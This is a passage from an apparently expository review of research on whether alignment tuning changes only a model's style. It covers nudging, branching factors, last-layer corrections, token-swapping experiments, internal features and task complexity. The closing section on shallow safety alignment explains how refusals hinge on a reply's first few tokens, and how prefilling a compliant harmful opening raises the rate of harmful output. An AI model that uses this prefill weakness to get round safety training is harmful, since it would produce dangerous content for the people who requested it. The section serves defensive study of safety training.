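A base model can also write most of an answer itself, with help only where it is uncertain about the next token. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) found that this uncertainty is a good predictor of where tuning matters. On a set of maths problems, when Llama-2-70b's most probable next token had a probability below 10%, it differed from the tuned model's first choice more than 90% of the time. Only 11% of all positions had a top probability below 50%, but they included over 80% of the positions where the two models' first choices differed.

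In this method, the large base model writes until the probability of its most likely next word falls below a threshold of 30% or 40%. A much smaller tuned model then supplies one word, and the base model carries on. The small model contributes about a tenth of the output. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks of maths, reasoning and knowledge.

| Models (large and small) | Large base | Small tuned | Large tuned | Large base, nudged by small tuned |
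|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70b and 7b) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemma-2 (27b and 2b) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 74.4 | 70.3 |
| OLMo (7b and 1b) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 39.2 | 40.8 |

In all three model families, the nudged model did better than either of the models that produced its text. The most striking result was on a puzzle that involves joining the last letters of words. The large Gemma base model solved 6.7% of these puzzles and the small tuned model 4.7%, but together they solved 86.0%, slightly more than the large tuned model. Evidently the large base model already had most of the skill, and the small model's text prompted it to use that skill.

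These results avoid the objection to token-shift analysis, since the base model is mostly continuing its own text. They do not show that the words supplied by the small model were all stylistic. The small model supplies words whenever the base model is uncertain, and in a maths problem the uncertain word may be a number. Even a stock phrase such as "So, let's" can lead to step-by-step reasoning and change the final answer. Gemma also scored lower with nudging than with full tuning on the school maths problems of GSM8K, at 74.6% compared with 85.4%.

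### How tuning narrows a model's choices

Tuned models give more uniform answers than base models, which could mean that tuning has rebuilt the way they generate text. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, argue that it mostly steers them onto narrow paths that the base model already contained. They measure narrowness with the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step:

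$$B=\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{N}\,H(y_{1:N}\mid x)\Big)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, or total uncertainty, of an $N$-token response $y$ to a prompt $x$. A model that always chose among four equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 4.

In tests on the Llama family, base models usually had a branching factor two to five times that of their tuned versions. The difference was largest at the start of a response, where the branching factor could be about 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the tuned one. A value of 1.2 roughly corresponds to one token having a 95% probability and another having 5%.

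Yang and colleagues then repeated the nudging procedure, using the base Llama-3-70B to write the text and the tuned Llama-3-8B to supply single words. Most nudges came early, and the large model's branching factor soon dropped, though more slowly on MMLU's knowledge questions. Yang and colleagues conclude that a few stylistic words such as "Sure" are enough to bring a base model into the narrow range typical of tuned models.

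Another of their experiments complicates this conclusion. When they replaced the beginning of a model's context with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued, in both base and tuned models. Models tend to narrow their choices as they build on their own text, whatever that text is. Showing that stylistic words have a special effect would also require inserting neutral words at the same positions. Part of the drop attributed to stylistic words may even come from the procedure itself, because another model handles the steps where the base model is least certain.

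Two models can also each have a branching factor of 1.2 and be almost certain of different answers, so a similarly narrow range of outputs doesn't show that their answers are similar. The nudging experiment supports the claim that tuned models' predictability was already available in the base model, but the benchmark scores are better evidence that the content of their answers was too.

Yang and colleagues also used a story-writing task to measure how much each stage of tuning contributed to the narrowing. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, SFT accounted for a drop of 42.3% and DPO for a drop of 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO accounted for the larger drop, 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. In a separate set of models, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO and PPO each lowered it further, to 2.17.

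Iterative DPO narrowed that last set of models less than ordinary DPO did. Yang and colleagues suggest that the fresh responses it samples expose the model to options that a fixed dataset would leave out. This cannot be the full explanation, because PPO also samples new responses and narrowed the model as much as ordinary DPO.

### What the last layer can learn

The experiments with URIAL and nudging show that superficial methods can achieve much of what tuning does. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much. A language model's many layers turn the preceding text into a list of numbers, $f(x)$, and a final matrix $W$ turns those numbers into a score for every possible next token. The researchers froze everything in the base model except this last step and trained a correction $\Delta W$, so that the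 scores became

$$(W_{\text{base}}+\Delta W)\,f_{\text{base}}(x)$$

Chen and colleagues chose the correction that brought the base model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to the tuned model's. The corrected model processes the text exactly as the base model does and can differ only in the probabilities it then assigns to the next token. They call what the correction captures "superficial knowledge".

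The next table gives the share of tuning's improvement that the correction reproduced, calculated from their results. A value of 100% means the correction did as well as full tuning.

| Model | Maths (GSM8K) | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | Harmful requests (AdvBench) | Toxic text (ToxiGen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 53% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-2 13B | 62% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 74% | 93% | 100% |
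| Qwen 3B | 38% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

The figures of 58% for maths and 78% for truthfulness in the paper's introduction are for the two Llama-2 models combined. The maths figures for the other two models are much lower, although Qwen's is uncertain because full tuning improved its accuracy by only 8.5 points.

On one of the maths problems, the correction improved the base model's method, but the answer was still wrong. A customer buys three kinds of pastry by the dozen, and the right total is $694. The base model added the three prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the correction, it worked through the purchase step by step and got all three subtotals right, but then added them up to $894. The tuned model used a similar layout and reached $694. Given the tuned model's text up to that point, the base model would have written an 8 where the tuned model wrote a 6. Token-shift analysis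 would count this as one small difference among several stylistic ones.

The correction matched the tuned model almost perfectly over roughly the first ten tokens and less well after that. Early differences are therefore large but easy to reproduce, while later ones are smaller and seem to depend on how the model processes the text. This supports Lin and colleagues' view more for the start of an answer than for the rest.

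Chen and colleagues also found that a correction of this kind carries over between models of different sizes. Using Llama-2 7B, they trained a variant that works from the base model's token scores, then applied it to the 13B model. The larger model's maths accuracy rose from 6.6% to 16.8%, compared with 32.4% after full tuning. The share of harmful requests it fulfilled fell from 80% to zero. If the correction had contained much knowledge specific to the smaller model, it would probably not have transferred so well.

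Changes to the last layer may affect more than style. In Llama-2 7B, the layer's matrix contains about 131 million parameters, and retraining it can turn compliance into refusal, which matters far more to a user than a friendlier greeting. The researchers also trained the correction on questions from the same four datasets that they used for testing, so the near-perfect safety scores might not extend to other kinds of harmful request.

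In the same experiments, tuning Llama-2 7B on LIMA's examples raised the share of harmful requests it fulfilled from 66% to 84%, while URIAL's prompt, which includes explicit safety instructions, reduced it to 7%. Adopting an assistant's style does not make a model refuse harmful requests unless the examples or instructions cover refusals. URIAL failed completely on Qwen, which tended to end its answer immediately.

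### A definition in terms of information

Researchers have defended the hypothesis by pointing to how few examples tuning needs, how few parameters it has to change, and how much a prompt can do. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, treat all three as the same kind of evidence. Each describes a short program that gets a model to perform a task. The program might contain a few training examples, a small set of changes to the weights, or a prompt. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the complexity of a task $T$ at performance level $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches this level with access to the model:

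$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

The hypothesis then becomes that, with a pretrained model available, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one. Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper limit on its length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested maths, translation and instruction following, and on some of these tasks they got strong performance from programs as small as 151 kilobytes, about the size of one image file.

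This definition makes the hypothesis easier to test, but the hypothesis no longer refers to style. A 151-kilobyte file can hold roughly 25,000 words of plain text, which could include facts and methods as well as a format. The definition also sets no program length above which the change stops counting as superficial.

In further measurements, getting the best performance out of a model that had only been pretrained could take programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training (the stages that include alignment tuning), programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same level. The ability was available after pretraining, as the hypothesis predicts, but post-training made it much easier to use.

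## The case that it changes more than style

People liked LIMA's answers after it was trained on a thousand examples, but people can like an answer that is wrong. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested tuned models on questions with checkable answers. They found that a model learns the expected format from about 100 examples, while its accuracy keeps rising with thousands more. Two further objections from other research are that a few changed tokens can decide whether a whole answer is right, and that tuning changes how a model works internally. Some of the evidence for these objections at least partly supports the superficial alignment hypothesis instead.

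### Accuracy keeps rising after the format settles

Raghavendra and colleagues applied SFT to base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families, using from 100 to 10,000 examples at a time. They trained separate models for school maths (GSM8K), coding, instruction following and "multihop" questions, which require combining two facts. For every model and task, accuracy $P$ grew roughly as a power of the number of examples $D$:

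$$P\propto D^{1/b}$$

The constant $b$ depends on the model and the task. If $b$ is 5, using ten times as many examples multiplies accuracy by $10^{1/5}$, or about 1.6. The law must fail eventually because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but more data kept improving accuracy well past the thousand examples that LIMA used. The pattern was least regular for instruction following, the task most like LIMA's conversations. For maths, the team found a similar trend on GSM1k, a private set of new problems, so the models had not simply memorized the test.

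The team also trained Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and trained other copies on 1,000 task examples, either maths or multihop questions. GPT-4o then judged which model gave the better answers, using LIMA's evaluation prompt.

| Test | Accuracy: LIMA data | Accuracy: task data | Judge preferred LIMA model | Judge preferred task model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
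| Multihop questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On maths, the judge nearly always preferred the model that gave far more wrong answers. This weakens any argument for the hypothesis that relies on win rates, including LIMA's. However, the multihop results show that a judge can agree with the answer key.

Format may explain part of the accuracy gap. The maths examples break each problem into smaller questions and put the final number after a fixed marker. LIMA's data does not use this layout, so the scoring program may have been unable to read some correct answers from a model trained on it. The same problem probably affected Hou and colleagues' results on MMLU-Pro.

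To separate format from reasoning, Raghavendra and colleagues collected the wrong answers that Llama-3 8B gave before training and after training on 100, 1,000 and all of the examples. They used GPT-4o to check each answer for formatting errors, reasoning errors and, in maths, arithmetic errors, and an answer could have more than one kind. Formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors continued to fall.

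The total number of mistakes closely followed the number of reasoning errors, with an R-squared of 0.98 for maths and 0.99 for multihop questions. The values for formatting errors were lower, at 0.93 and 0.83. The falling error counts are better evidence than these correlations, which add little because they appear to rest on only four amounts of training and because a wrong answer to such a question nearly always contains a reasoning error.

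It is harder to tell whether the models acquired new skills or became more reliable at using old ones. Models that started out better stayed ahead at every amount of data, and larger models gained more from additional examples. Both findings fit the view that pretraining determines most of what a model can do.

In a further experiment, on knowledge, the team wrote questions about 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's pretraining data ended. They wrote a direct question about each event, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a multihop one, such as who that artist's father is. They tested the base model and a version already tuned on older multihop questions, and gave both the news in one of two ways.

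| How the model got the news | Direct: base | Direct: tuned | Multihop: base | Multihop: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It did not | 8% | 32% | 12% | 27% |
| SFT on the events | 65% | 81% | 37% | 55% |
| The event appeared in the prompt | 49% | 86% | 34% | 71% |

Both models learned facts after pretraining, which contradicts the claim that knowledge comes entirely from pretraining. But developers rarely use alignment tuning to teach news, and Zhou and colleagues allowed for exceptions by writing "almost entirely". The more relevant finding is that earlier tuning on unrelated questions made the model much better at using the new facts.

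The first row favours the hypothesis. Tuning raised accuracy on direct questions from 8% to 32% although the tuning data contained none of the events. The extra correct answers must have come from guesses or from information the base model had but did not use.

All of these experiments used SFT. They show that tuning on task data improves more than format, but they do not test whether preference tuning does the same.

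### A few tokens can decide an answer

For Llama-2, Lin and colleagues classed 7.8% of positions as shifted, meaning that the base model ranked the tuned model's token fourth or lower. That sounds like a small change, but a reply contains many tokens. If each position shifts independently with this probability, the chance that a 100-token reply contains no shift is

$$(1-0.078)^{100}\approx0.0003$$

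or about 0.03%. The average reply of this length would contain about eight shifts. Even at a rate of 1% per token, a 1,000-token reply would escape without a shift only about 0.004% of the time. Real shifts cluster near the start of a reply, so they are not independent, and more replies may be free of them than the calculation implies. Still, a low share of changed tokens is compatible with a change in nearly every reply.

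Those changes may not matter, since adding "Thank you for asking!" may leave the rest of an answer intact. *Sparse but Critical* tested whether they do by swapping tokens between a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and two versions of it trained with reinforcement learning. The test problems came from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. One trained version, SimpleRL, used GRPO. The other used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty and allows larger changes.

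The researchers first compared the models' next-token probabilities at every position in the trained model's answers, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Unlike the KL divergence, this measure is the same in both directions and never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69. It was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. SFT on the same base model changed many more positions, so not all tuning makes such sparse changes.

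In the swapping test, the base model wrote an answer, and before each token the researchers compared its probabilities with the trained model's. Where the divergence exceeded a threshold, the trained model supplied the token, and the base model then continued. In the reverse test, the trained model wrote the answer and the base model supplied tokens. The table includes only swaps that changed the token.

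| Test and trained model | Tokens changed per answer | Share of answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL tokens into base | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| AIME 2024, base tokens into SimpleRL | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO tokens into base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| AIME 2024, base tokens into DAPO | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |
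| AIME 2025, SimpleRL tokens into base | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | Over 14% |
| AIME 2025, base tokens into SimpleRL | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | Under 4% |

Replacing a few percent of the tokens was enough to add or remove the whole benefit of training. Accuracy changed gradually as the researchers allowed more replacements, so the benefit did not depend on one word. Most of the base model's replacements looked reasonable, and some meant much the same as the original tokens, yet the answers were still wrong.

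Part of this result follows from the design. If the researchers swap every token where the models clearly disagree, the remaining tokens come from places where the models nearly agree, so the mixed text must resemble the trained model's. The paper proves this for a threshold $\varepsilon$ on the KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathrm{mix}}\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{RL}})\le\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[N_0]$$

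Here $P_{\mathrm{mix}}$ is the distribution of answers that the base model writes with swaps, $P_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the trained model's distribution, and $N_0$ is the number of tokens written without a swap. The small number of swaps needed is the informative finding. But the base model received more help than that number suggests, because the trained model also had to run at every position to identify where to swap.

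The same data support one half of the superficial alignment hypothesis, because reinforcement learning mostly selected tokens that were already plausible under the base model. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the trained model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top-ranked tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% under the base model.

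Most of the token changes that raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to 44% would not count as shifts by Lin and colleagues' standard, because the new tokens were already among the base model's three most likely choices. Counting shifted tokens can therefore leave out much of what makes a trained model better.

The changed tokens are also hard to classify as style or content. They included common function words, terms used in reasoning and fragments of equations, while numerals and operators mostly stayed the same. A word such as "the" could be at a position with a large change in one sentence and no change in another, depending on where the word led the solution. DAPO also changed some tokens that the base model had been confident about. Nudging would miss these because it intervenes only where the base model is uncertain.

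A later experiment in the paper gives less support to the idea that a few tokens account for all the improvement. The researchers retrained a 7-billion-parameter model with extra weight on the tokens whose probabilities were changing most, and its average score on three maths tests rose from 42.5% to 45.1%. Putting the extra weight on the tokens that were changing least raised the score almost as much, to 44.9%.

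These results come from reinforcement learning on maths, where one bad step can ruin an answer. A mistake usually does less damage in a conversation, and preference tuning may change different tokens. The experiment shows that changing a small share of tokens can transform performance, but not how often preference tuning does this.

### Changes inside the model

Researchers have also looked for the effects of tuning in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many features respond to something recognizable, such as list formatting or flattery.

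Ferrao and colleagues froze the instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, then trained a small adapter that could influence the model only by strengthening or weakening features at one layer. They used UltraFeedback data and the SimPO loss, so the experiment does not directly test DPO. An AI classifier sorted the features into groups, including "style" (punctuation, lists and other formatting) and "alignment" (ethics, safety and honesty).

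The adapter increased the style features' share of all active features and reduced the alignment features' share. To find out which mattered, the team switched off the adapter's control over one group at a time and measured the SimPO loss, where lower is better.

| | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in alignment features' share | −44% | −54% |
| Change in style features' share | +155% | +256% |
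| Loss without the adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Loss with the adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Loss with alignment control switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Loss with style control switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |

The adapter learned to tell chosen from rejected responses largely through presentation, and hardly needed the features related to honesty or safety. This is evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, or at least for the claim that preference tuning rewards style.

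However, the adapter made the 9-billion-parameter model a much worse assistant. Its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75.7% to zero. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapter pushed style features to extremes because SimPO has no KL penalty. A successfully tuned model may learn to rely on different features from this broken one.

Style was also less necessary than the table suggests. When the team trained a new adapter for the 9-billion-parameter model without access to style features, the loss fell to 2.62, close to the original adapter's 2.46, so the preference pairs evidently contain other information that training can use. The smaller model depended more on style, and its loss without those features fell only to 3.90.

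Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, studied a different kind of internal change. They looked for a direction in the activations of Qwen3-8B that reflects whether the model is on course to succeed. To find it, they used 300 artificial conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and a user replies with +1 or −1. Once the assistant had worked out the rule, the researchers compared the model's activations before and after the words that satisfied it. The average difference is the value axis.

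The axis also seems to track confidence outside this game. When the researchers pushed Qwen3-8B's activations towards high value, the model reconsidered its maths solutions less often and wrote code with fewer comments. Pushing towards low value had the opposite effects.

They then used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to prefer a particular word, such as "accordion", in a list of four or five options. After training, the models picked the preferred word 88% of the time, up from 27%. Although the DPO loss doesn't refer to the value axis, the preferred word also scored highest on that axis more often, 36.2% of the time on average, up from 21%. This rate rose in 44 of the 50 models.

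The effect also appeared in an unrelated task. Jiang and colleagues asked 20 of these models to solve programming problems using the preferred word in function and variable names. The models wrote shorter code with fewer comments than when they used other words. Models trained to avoid a word wrote longer code with more comments when they had to use it.

These changes go deeper than a preference for certain words, because DPO linked the preferred word to an existing axis that also affects how the model approaches other tasks. The visible result was still mostly a change in presentation. Jiang and colleagues measured how much explanation accompanied the code, but not whether the preferred word made the code less correct.

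The axis accounts for only part of what the models learned from DPO. They picked the preferred word 88% of the time, but that word scored highest on the axis in only about a third of cases. Raising an option's value within the user's prompt also did not make the original model choose it more often. The change in value may therefore be a side effect of the new preference rather than its cause. The study also covers one main model and a highly artificial preference.

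To test the effect of ordinary post-training, the team also scored about 57,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on the axis in both Qwen3-8B and its base model. In the tuned model, requests to extract information from a text made up 33% of the highest-scoring quarter of prompts and none of the lowest-scoring quarter. Politically sensitive questions, such as whether Taiwan is part of China, tended to score low. The base model showed neither pattern. Post-training apparently changed which requests the model treats with confidence, although an axis built from the tuned model may also fit the base model less well.

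### Old machinery, different answers

Gupta and Gupta (2026) provide the most direct test of whether tuning builds new mechanisms, in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*. They studied what a model does when its prompt contradicts a fact it learned in training. Following the prompt is useful when, for example, it includes a document with newer information than the training data.

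They trained nine versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct: five with GRPO, three with SFT and one with DPO. They first selected facts that the original model knew, then put a false alternative in the prompt. Among answers that followed either the model's own knowledge or the prompt, but not both, the original model followed the prompt 55.8% of the time. GRPO raised this by 0.4 to 3.6 points, SFT on conflicting facts by 6.2 points and DPO by 8.7 points. On a second test, which used the same kind of data as DPO's training pairs, DPO raised the rate from 58.6% to 96.4%.

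Gupta and Gupta then looked for the attention heads behind this behaviour. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. They disabled each of the original model's 336 heads in turn and listed the eight whose removal had the largest effect. They did the same for six of the nine trained versions, and each version's list shared seven or eight heads with the original model's. The list for a control task, in which the model recalled facts without a conflict, shared none.

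They also measured a direction in the original model's activations that separates cases where it follows the prompt from cases where it follows its memory. When they subtracted this direction from the DPO model, it followed the prompt in 42.5% of cases, compared with 70.1% when they subtracted a random direction of the same size. For the model trained with SFT on conflicts, the figures were 26.7% and 67.2%. The subtraction also left more answers undecided between the prompt and memory, so it did not simply restore the original behaviour.

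Adding the direction to the original model, without any training, had the reverse effect, raising the share of answers that followed only the prompt from 46.7% to 56.9%. DPO reached 75.9% on the same questions, so adding the direction reproduced 35% of DPO's gain. Adding it more strongly reproduced 40%, but changed the model's other predictions more than the researchers' safety limit allowed.

DPO also achieved about 90% of its gain in the first fifth of training, and the direction hardly changed at any point. This fits the idea that training strengthened an existing mechanism. But most of DPO's gain remains unexplained, and Gupta and Gupta acknowledge that training may have added computations they did not measure.

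Their results support the hypothesis's claim about where abilities come from, but not its claim about what tuning changes. When a model follows a document instead of its memory, the facts in its answer change, even if it uses the same attention heads as before tuning. Tuning can therefore change a model in ways that matter to its users without giving it new mechanisms.

The value-axis study gives similar evidence, since DPO used a signal that already existed. Of the three studies, only Ferrao and colleagues' links preference tuning mainly to style, and the adapter in that study ruined the model's answers. All three studies also trained models that had already been post-trained, so "pre-existing" means present before the latest round of tuning. Earlier tuning may have created some of what the researchers found.

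### Measuring how much information tuning adds

Vergara-Browne and colleagues try to settle the dispute by replacing words such as "knowledge" and "style" with a quantity that one can estimate. Their task complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. A task $T$ has four parts: a set of possible inputs $\mathcal{X}$, a set of possible outputs $\mathcal{Y}$, a distribution $p$ over the inputs, and a function $S$ that scores each pair of input and output. The score of a program $P$ is its average over the inputs, and $C(T_\delta)$ is the task's complexity when the program has no access to a model:

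$$\mathrm{score}_T(P)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[S(x,P(x))\big],\qquad C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\}$$

For school maths, an input is a problem, and $S$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program that solved 90% of problems without a language model would need to handle ordinary English, plan a solution and calculate the result, so it would presumably be very long. A program that can call on a pretrained model with weights $\theta$ may need little more than a good prompt. The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task:

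$$I(T_\delta;\theta)=C(T_\delta)-C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$$

Vergara-Browne and colleagues call a model $(b,\delta)$-adaptable to a task if $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)\le b$, which means a program of at most $b$ bits can get the model to performance level $\delta$. The hypothesis requires this to hold for many complex tasks with a small $b$ and a high $\delta$.

When a program contains a prompt or training examples, the model itself compresses the text. A token that the model gives a 50% probability takes one bit to store, and a token that it gives a 1% probability takes about 6.6 bits, so text that the model already expects takes few bits.

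On GSM8K, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of about 545 bytes raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. Much longer programs hardly improved on that. In translation from English to French, a program of about 500 bytes raised Olmo 3 7B's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

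The shortest programs contain very little information about the task, which is strong evidence that Olmo 3 32B could already do most of the maths. Most of these programs were prompts, and the Python code for running a prompt takes up 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit program was one of these, its compressed prompt took up only about 80 bytes.

These results also suggest how to reconcile the hypothesis with Raghavendra and colleagues' findings. A small program can reach a high score while a slightly higher score requires far more information, so a model can become good at a task with little tuning but need much more to become as good as possible. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition allows for both because it includes the performance level $\delta$.

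The drawback is that the hypothesis becomes easier to satisfy. Training Llama-3 on a thousand maths examples raised its accuracy to 46.5%, compared with 14.7% for LIMA's data. That result now supports the hypothesis, because a thousand examples make a short program, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues presented it as evidence against the hypothesis. The two teams largely agree on what happens but disagree on whether learning to solve more problems from a small dataset should count as superficial.

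The definition also changes how to read the experiment in which Chen, Perin and colleagues retrained only a model's last layer. They treated anything this could not reproduce, including much of the gain in maths, as more than superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that retraining the last layer gave longer and less accurate programs than other methods did. It may therefore have failed to reproduce those gains because it is a poor way of reaching the model's abilities.

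### What pretraining and post-training each contribute

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurements on models with random weights, pretrained models and post-trained models. Pretraining made good performance reachable. The best maths score they could get from Olmo 3 7B rose from 1.1% with random weights to 67.6% after pretraining, and the best instruction-following score rose from 26.6% to 68.5%.

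The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a fairly long program to reach its best scores, about 625 kilobytes for maths and 3.1 megabytes for instruction following. After post-training, a much shorter program could reach the same performance, and programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made almost no difference.

Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best scores, from 58.4% to 82.8% in maths and from 49.6% to 70.5% on instruction following. None of the programs the team tried brought the pretrained model up to the higher scores, so the results do not show that post-training only uncovers what the pretrained model could already do.

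Post-training may also have added a lot of information to a model even when the program for the post-trained model is short. The measure treats the model's weights as given, so whatever post-training put into them does not count towards the program's length. The post-training data for both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included training examples for the same maths and instruction-following tests, so much of the information needed for those tests may already have been in the weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and tried to address it with two further tasks.

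The reported lengths are upper bounds, and they can be very loose. After pretraining, SmolLM3 reached its best maths score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of all its weights, which suggests the program stored a complete retrained copy of the model. The maths dataset compresses to about 4 megabytes, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training could in principle be over a thousand times shorter.

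Another reason for caution about the smallest figures is that they depend on the programming language. In theory, the choice of language changes a task's complexity by no more than a fixed constant, but that constant could easily exceed a few thousand bits. The team also left Python's libraries out of the program lengths. Comparisons between programs are therefore more meaningful than the claim that a task takes exactly 545 bytes. The team had no practical way to estimate how long a program would have to be without a pretrained model, so they could not calculate how much information a model contains about a task.

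Task complexity measures performance on tasks, and the experiments covered maths, translation and instruction following, not values such as honesty or a commitment to avoid harm. If the task were to refuse harmful requests, a short program might score 99%, but an attacker needs only the 1% of cases where the model fails. The score is also an average over a chosen set of requests, so it would not show how the model behaves under pressure or on unfamiliar requests.

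## Safety training and the first few words of a reply

If tuning mostly changes how a model begins its answers, that may matter little to users of an ordinary assistant. But it is risky when requests are harmful, because a refusal that depends on its first few words can fail if the reply begins differently. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) called this problem "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, the first full account of it.

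On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful responses and the instruction-tuned Gemma-7B gave harmful responses to 2.1% of them, as judged by GPT-4. The Llama model began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

The team then gave the same instructions to the base versions of both models, supplied the first words of a refusal and let the models continue. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses.

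| Opening words supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

When replies were started with the longest refusal opening, models that had received no safety training were about as safe as the aligned ones. Text that begins by declining a request rarely goes on to fulfil it, and a base model learns this pattern in pretraining. Safety training can therefore produce refusals just by raising the probability of a few refusal phrases.

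To test whether training does this, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken model write harmful answers to the 330 instructions, then compared the aligned and base models' next-token probabilities along those answers. The KL divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Lin and colleagues had found a similar concentration in ordinary answers, but they measured it along text the tuned model had written itself. Here the text is a harmful answer, so low divergence at the later tokens means that once such an answer is under way, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would.

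That makes the protection fragile. When a reply already contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. Many jailbreaks work by making a compliant opening more likely, and repeated sampling sometimes produces one by chance. Safety training may still have some effect later in the reply, since over 40% of these continuations were harmless. But the base model produced harmful content only 68.6% of the time when no opening was supplied, so many of the harmless continuations may not be due to safety training.

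### Why training stops at the opening

The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a prompt $x$ is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of everything after it:

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

If the first factor is zero, the product is zero, even if the second factor is one. Training can therefore make a harmful answer very unlikely without changing what the model does after a bad start.

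Qi and colleagues point out that the usual training data do nothing to prevent this. People who write examples for SFT don't write replies that begin to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the replies. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a bad start for the reward model to penalize.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves a version of this argument for training that minimizes expected harm plus a KL penalty. Let $H_t$ be the expected harm of the finished reply given its first $t$ tokens, averaged over the ways the model might continue. The "harm information" at position $t$ is

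$$I_t=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(H_t\mid y_{<t})\big]$$

The total variance of harm can be divided among the token positions in a reply, and each position's share measures how much the choice of token there affects whether the reply turns out harmful. Suppose a model opens with a refusal half the time, and 10% of those replies end up harmful, compared with 90% of the others. If harm is either 0 or 1, its total variance is 0.25. The opening accounts for 0.16 of this, or 64%, which leaves 0.09 for all the later tokens together.

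Young shows that the training signal at a position is weaker when that position carries less information about harm. If the opening of a reply fully determined whether it was harmful, later tokens would receive no signal about harm, even with more data or longer training, and the KL penalty would favour keeping their probabilities as they were in the base model.

The strict result holds only if the first few tokens fully determine whether the reply is harmful. They did not quite do so in Qi and colleagues' tests, where about 14% of the base models' replies that opened with "I apologize" were still harmful. Young also allows for training on the opening to change later tokens as a side effect, because all positions share the same weights. In the theory, these changes are unrelated to harm, so a measurable difference between the aligned and base models late in a reply does not prove deeper safety.

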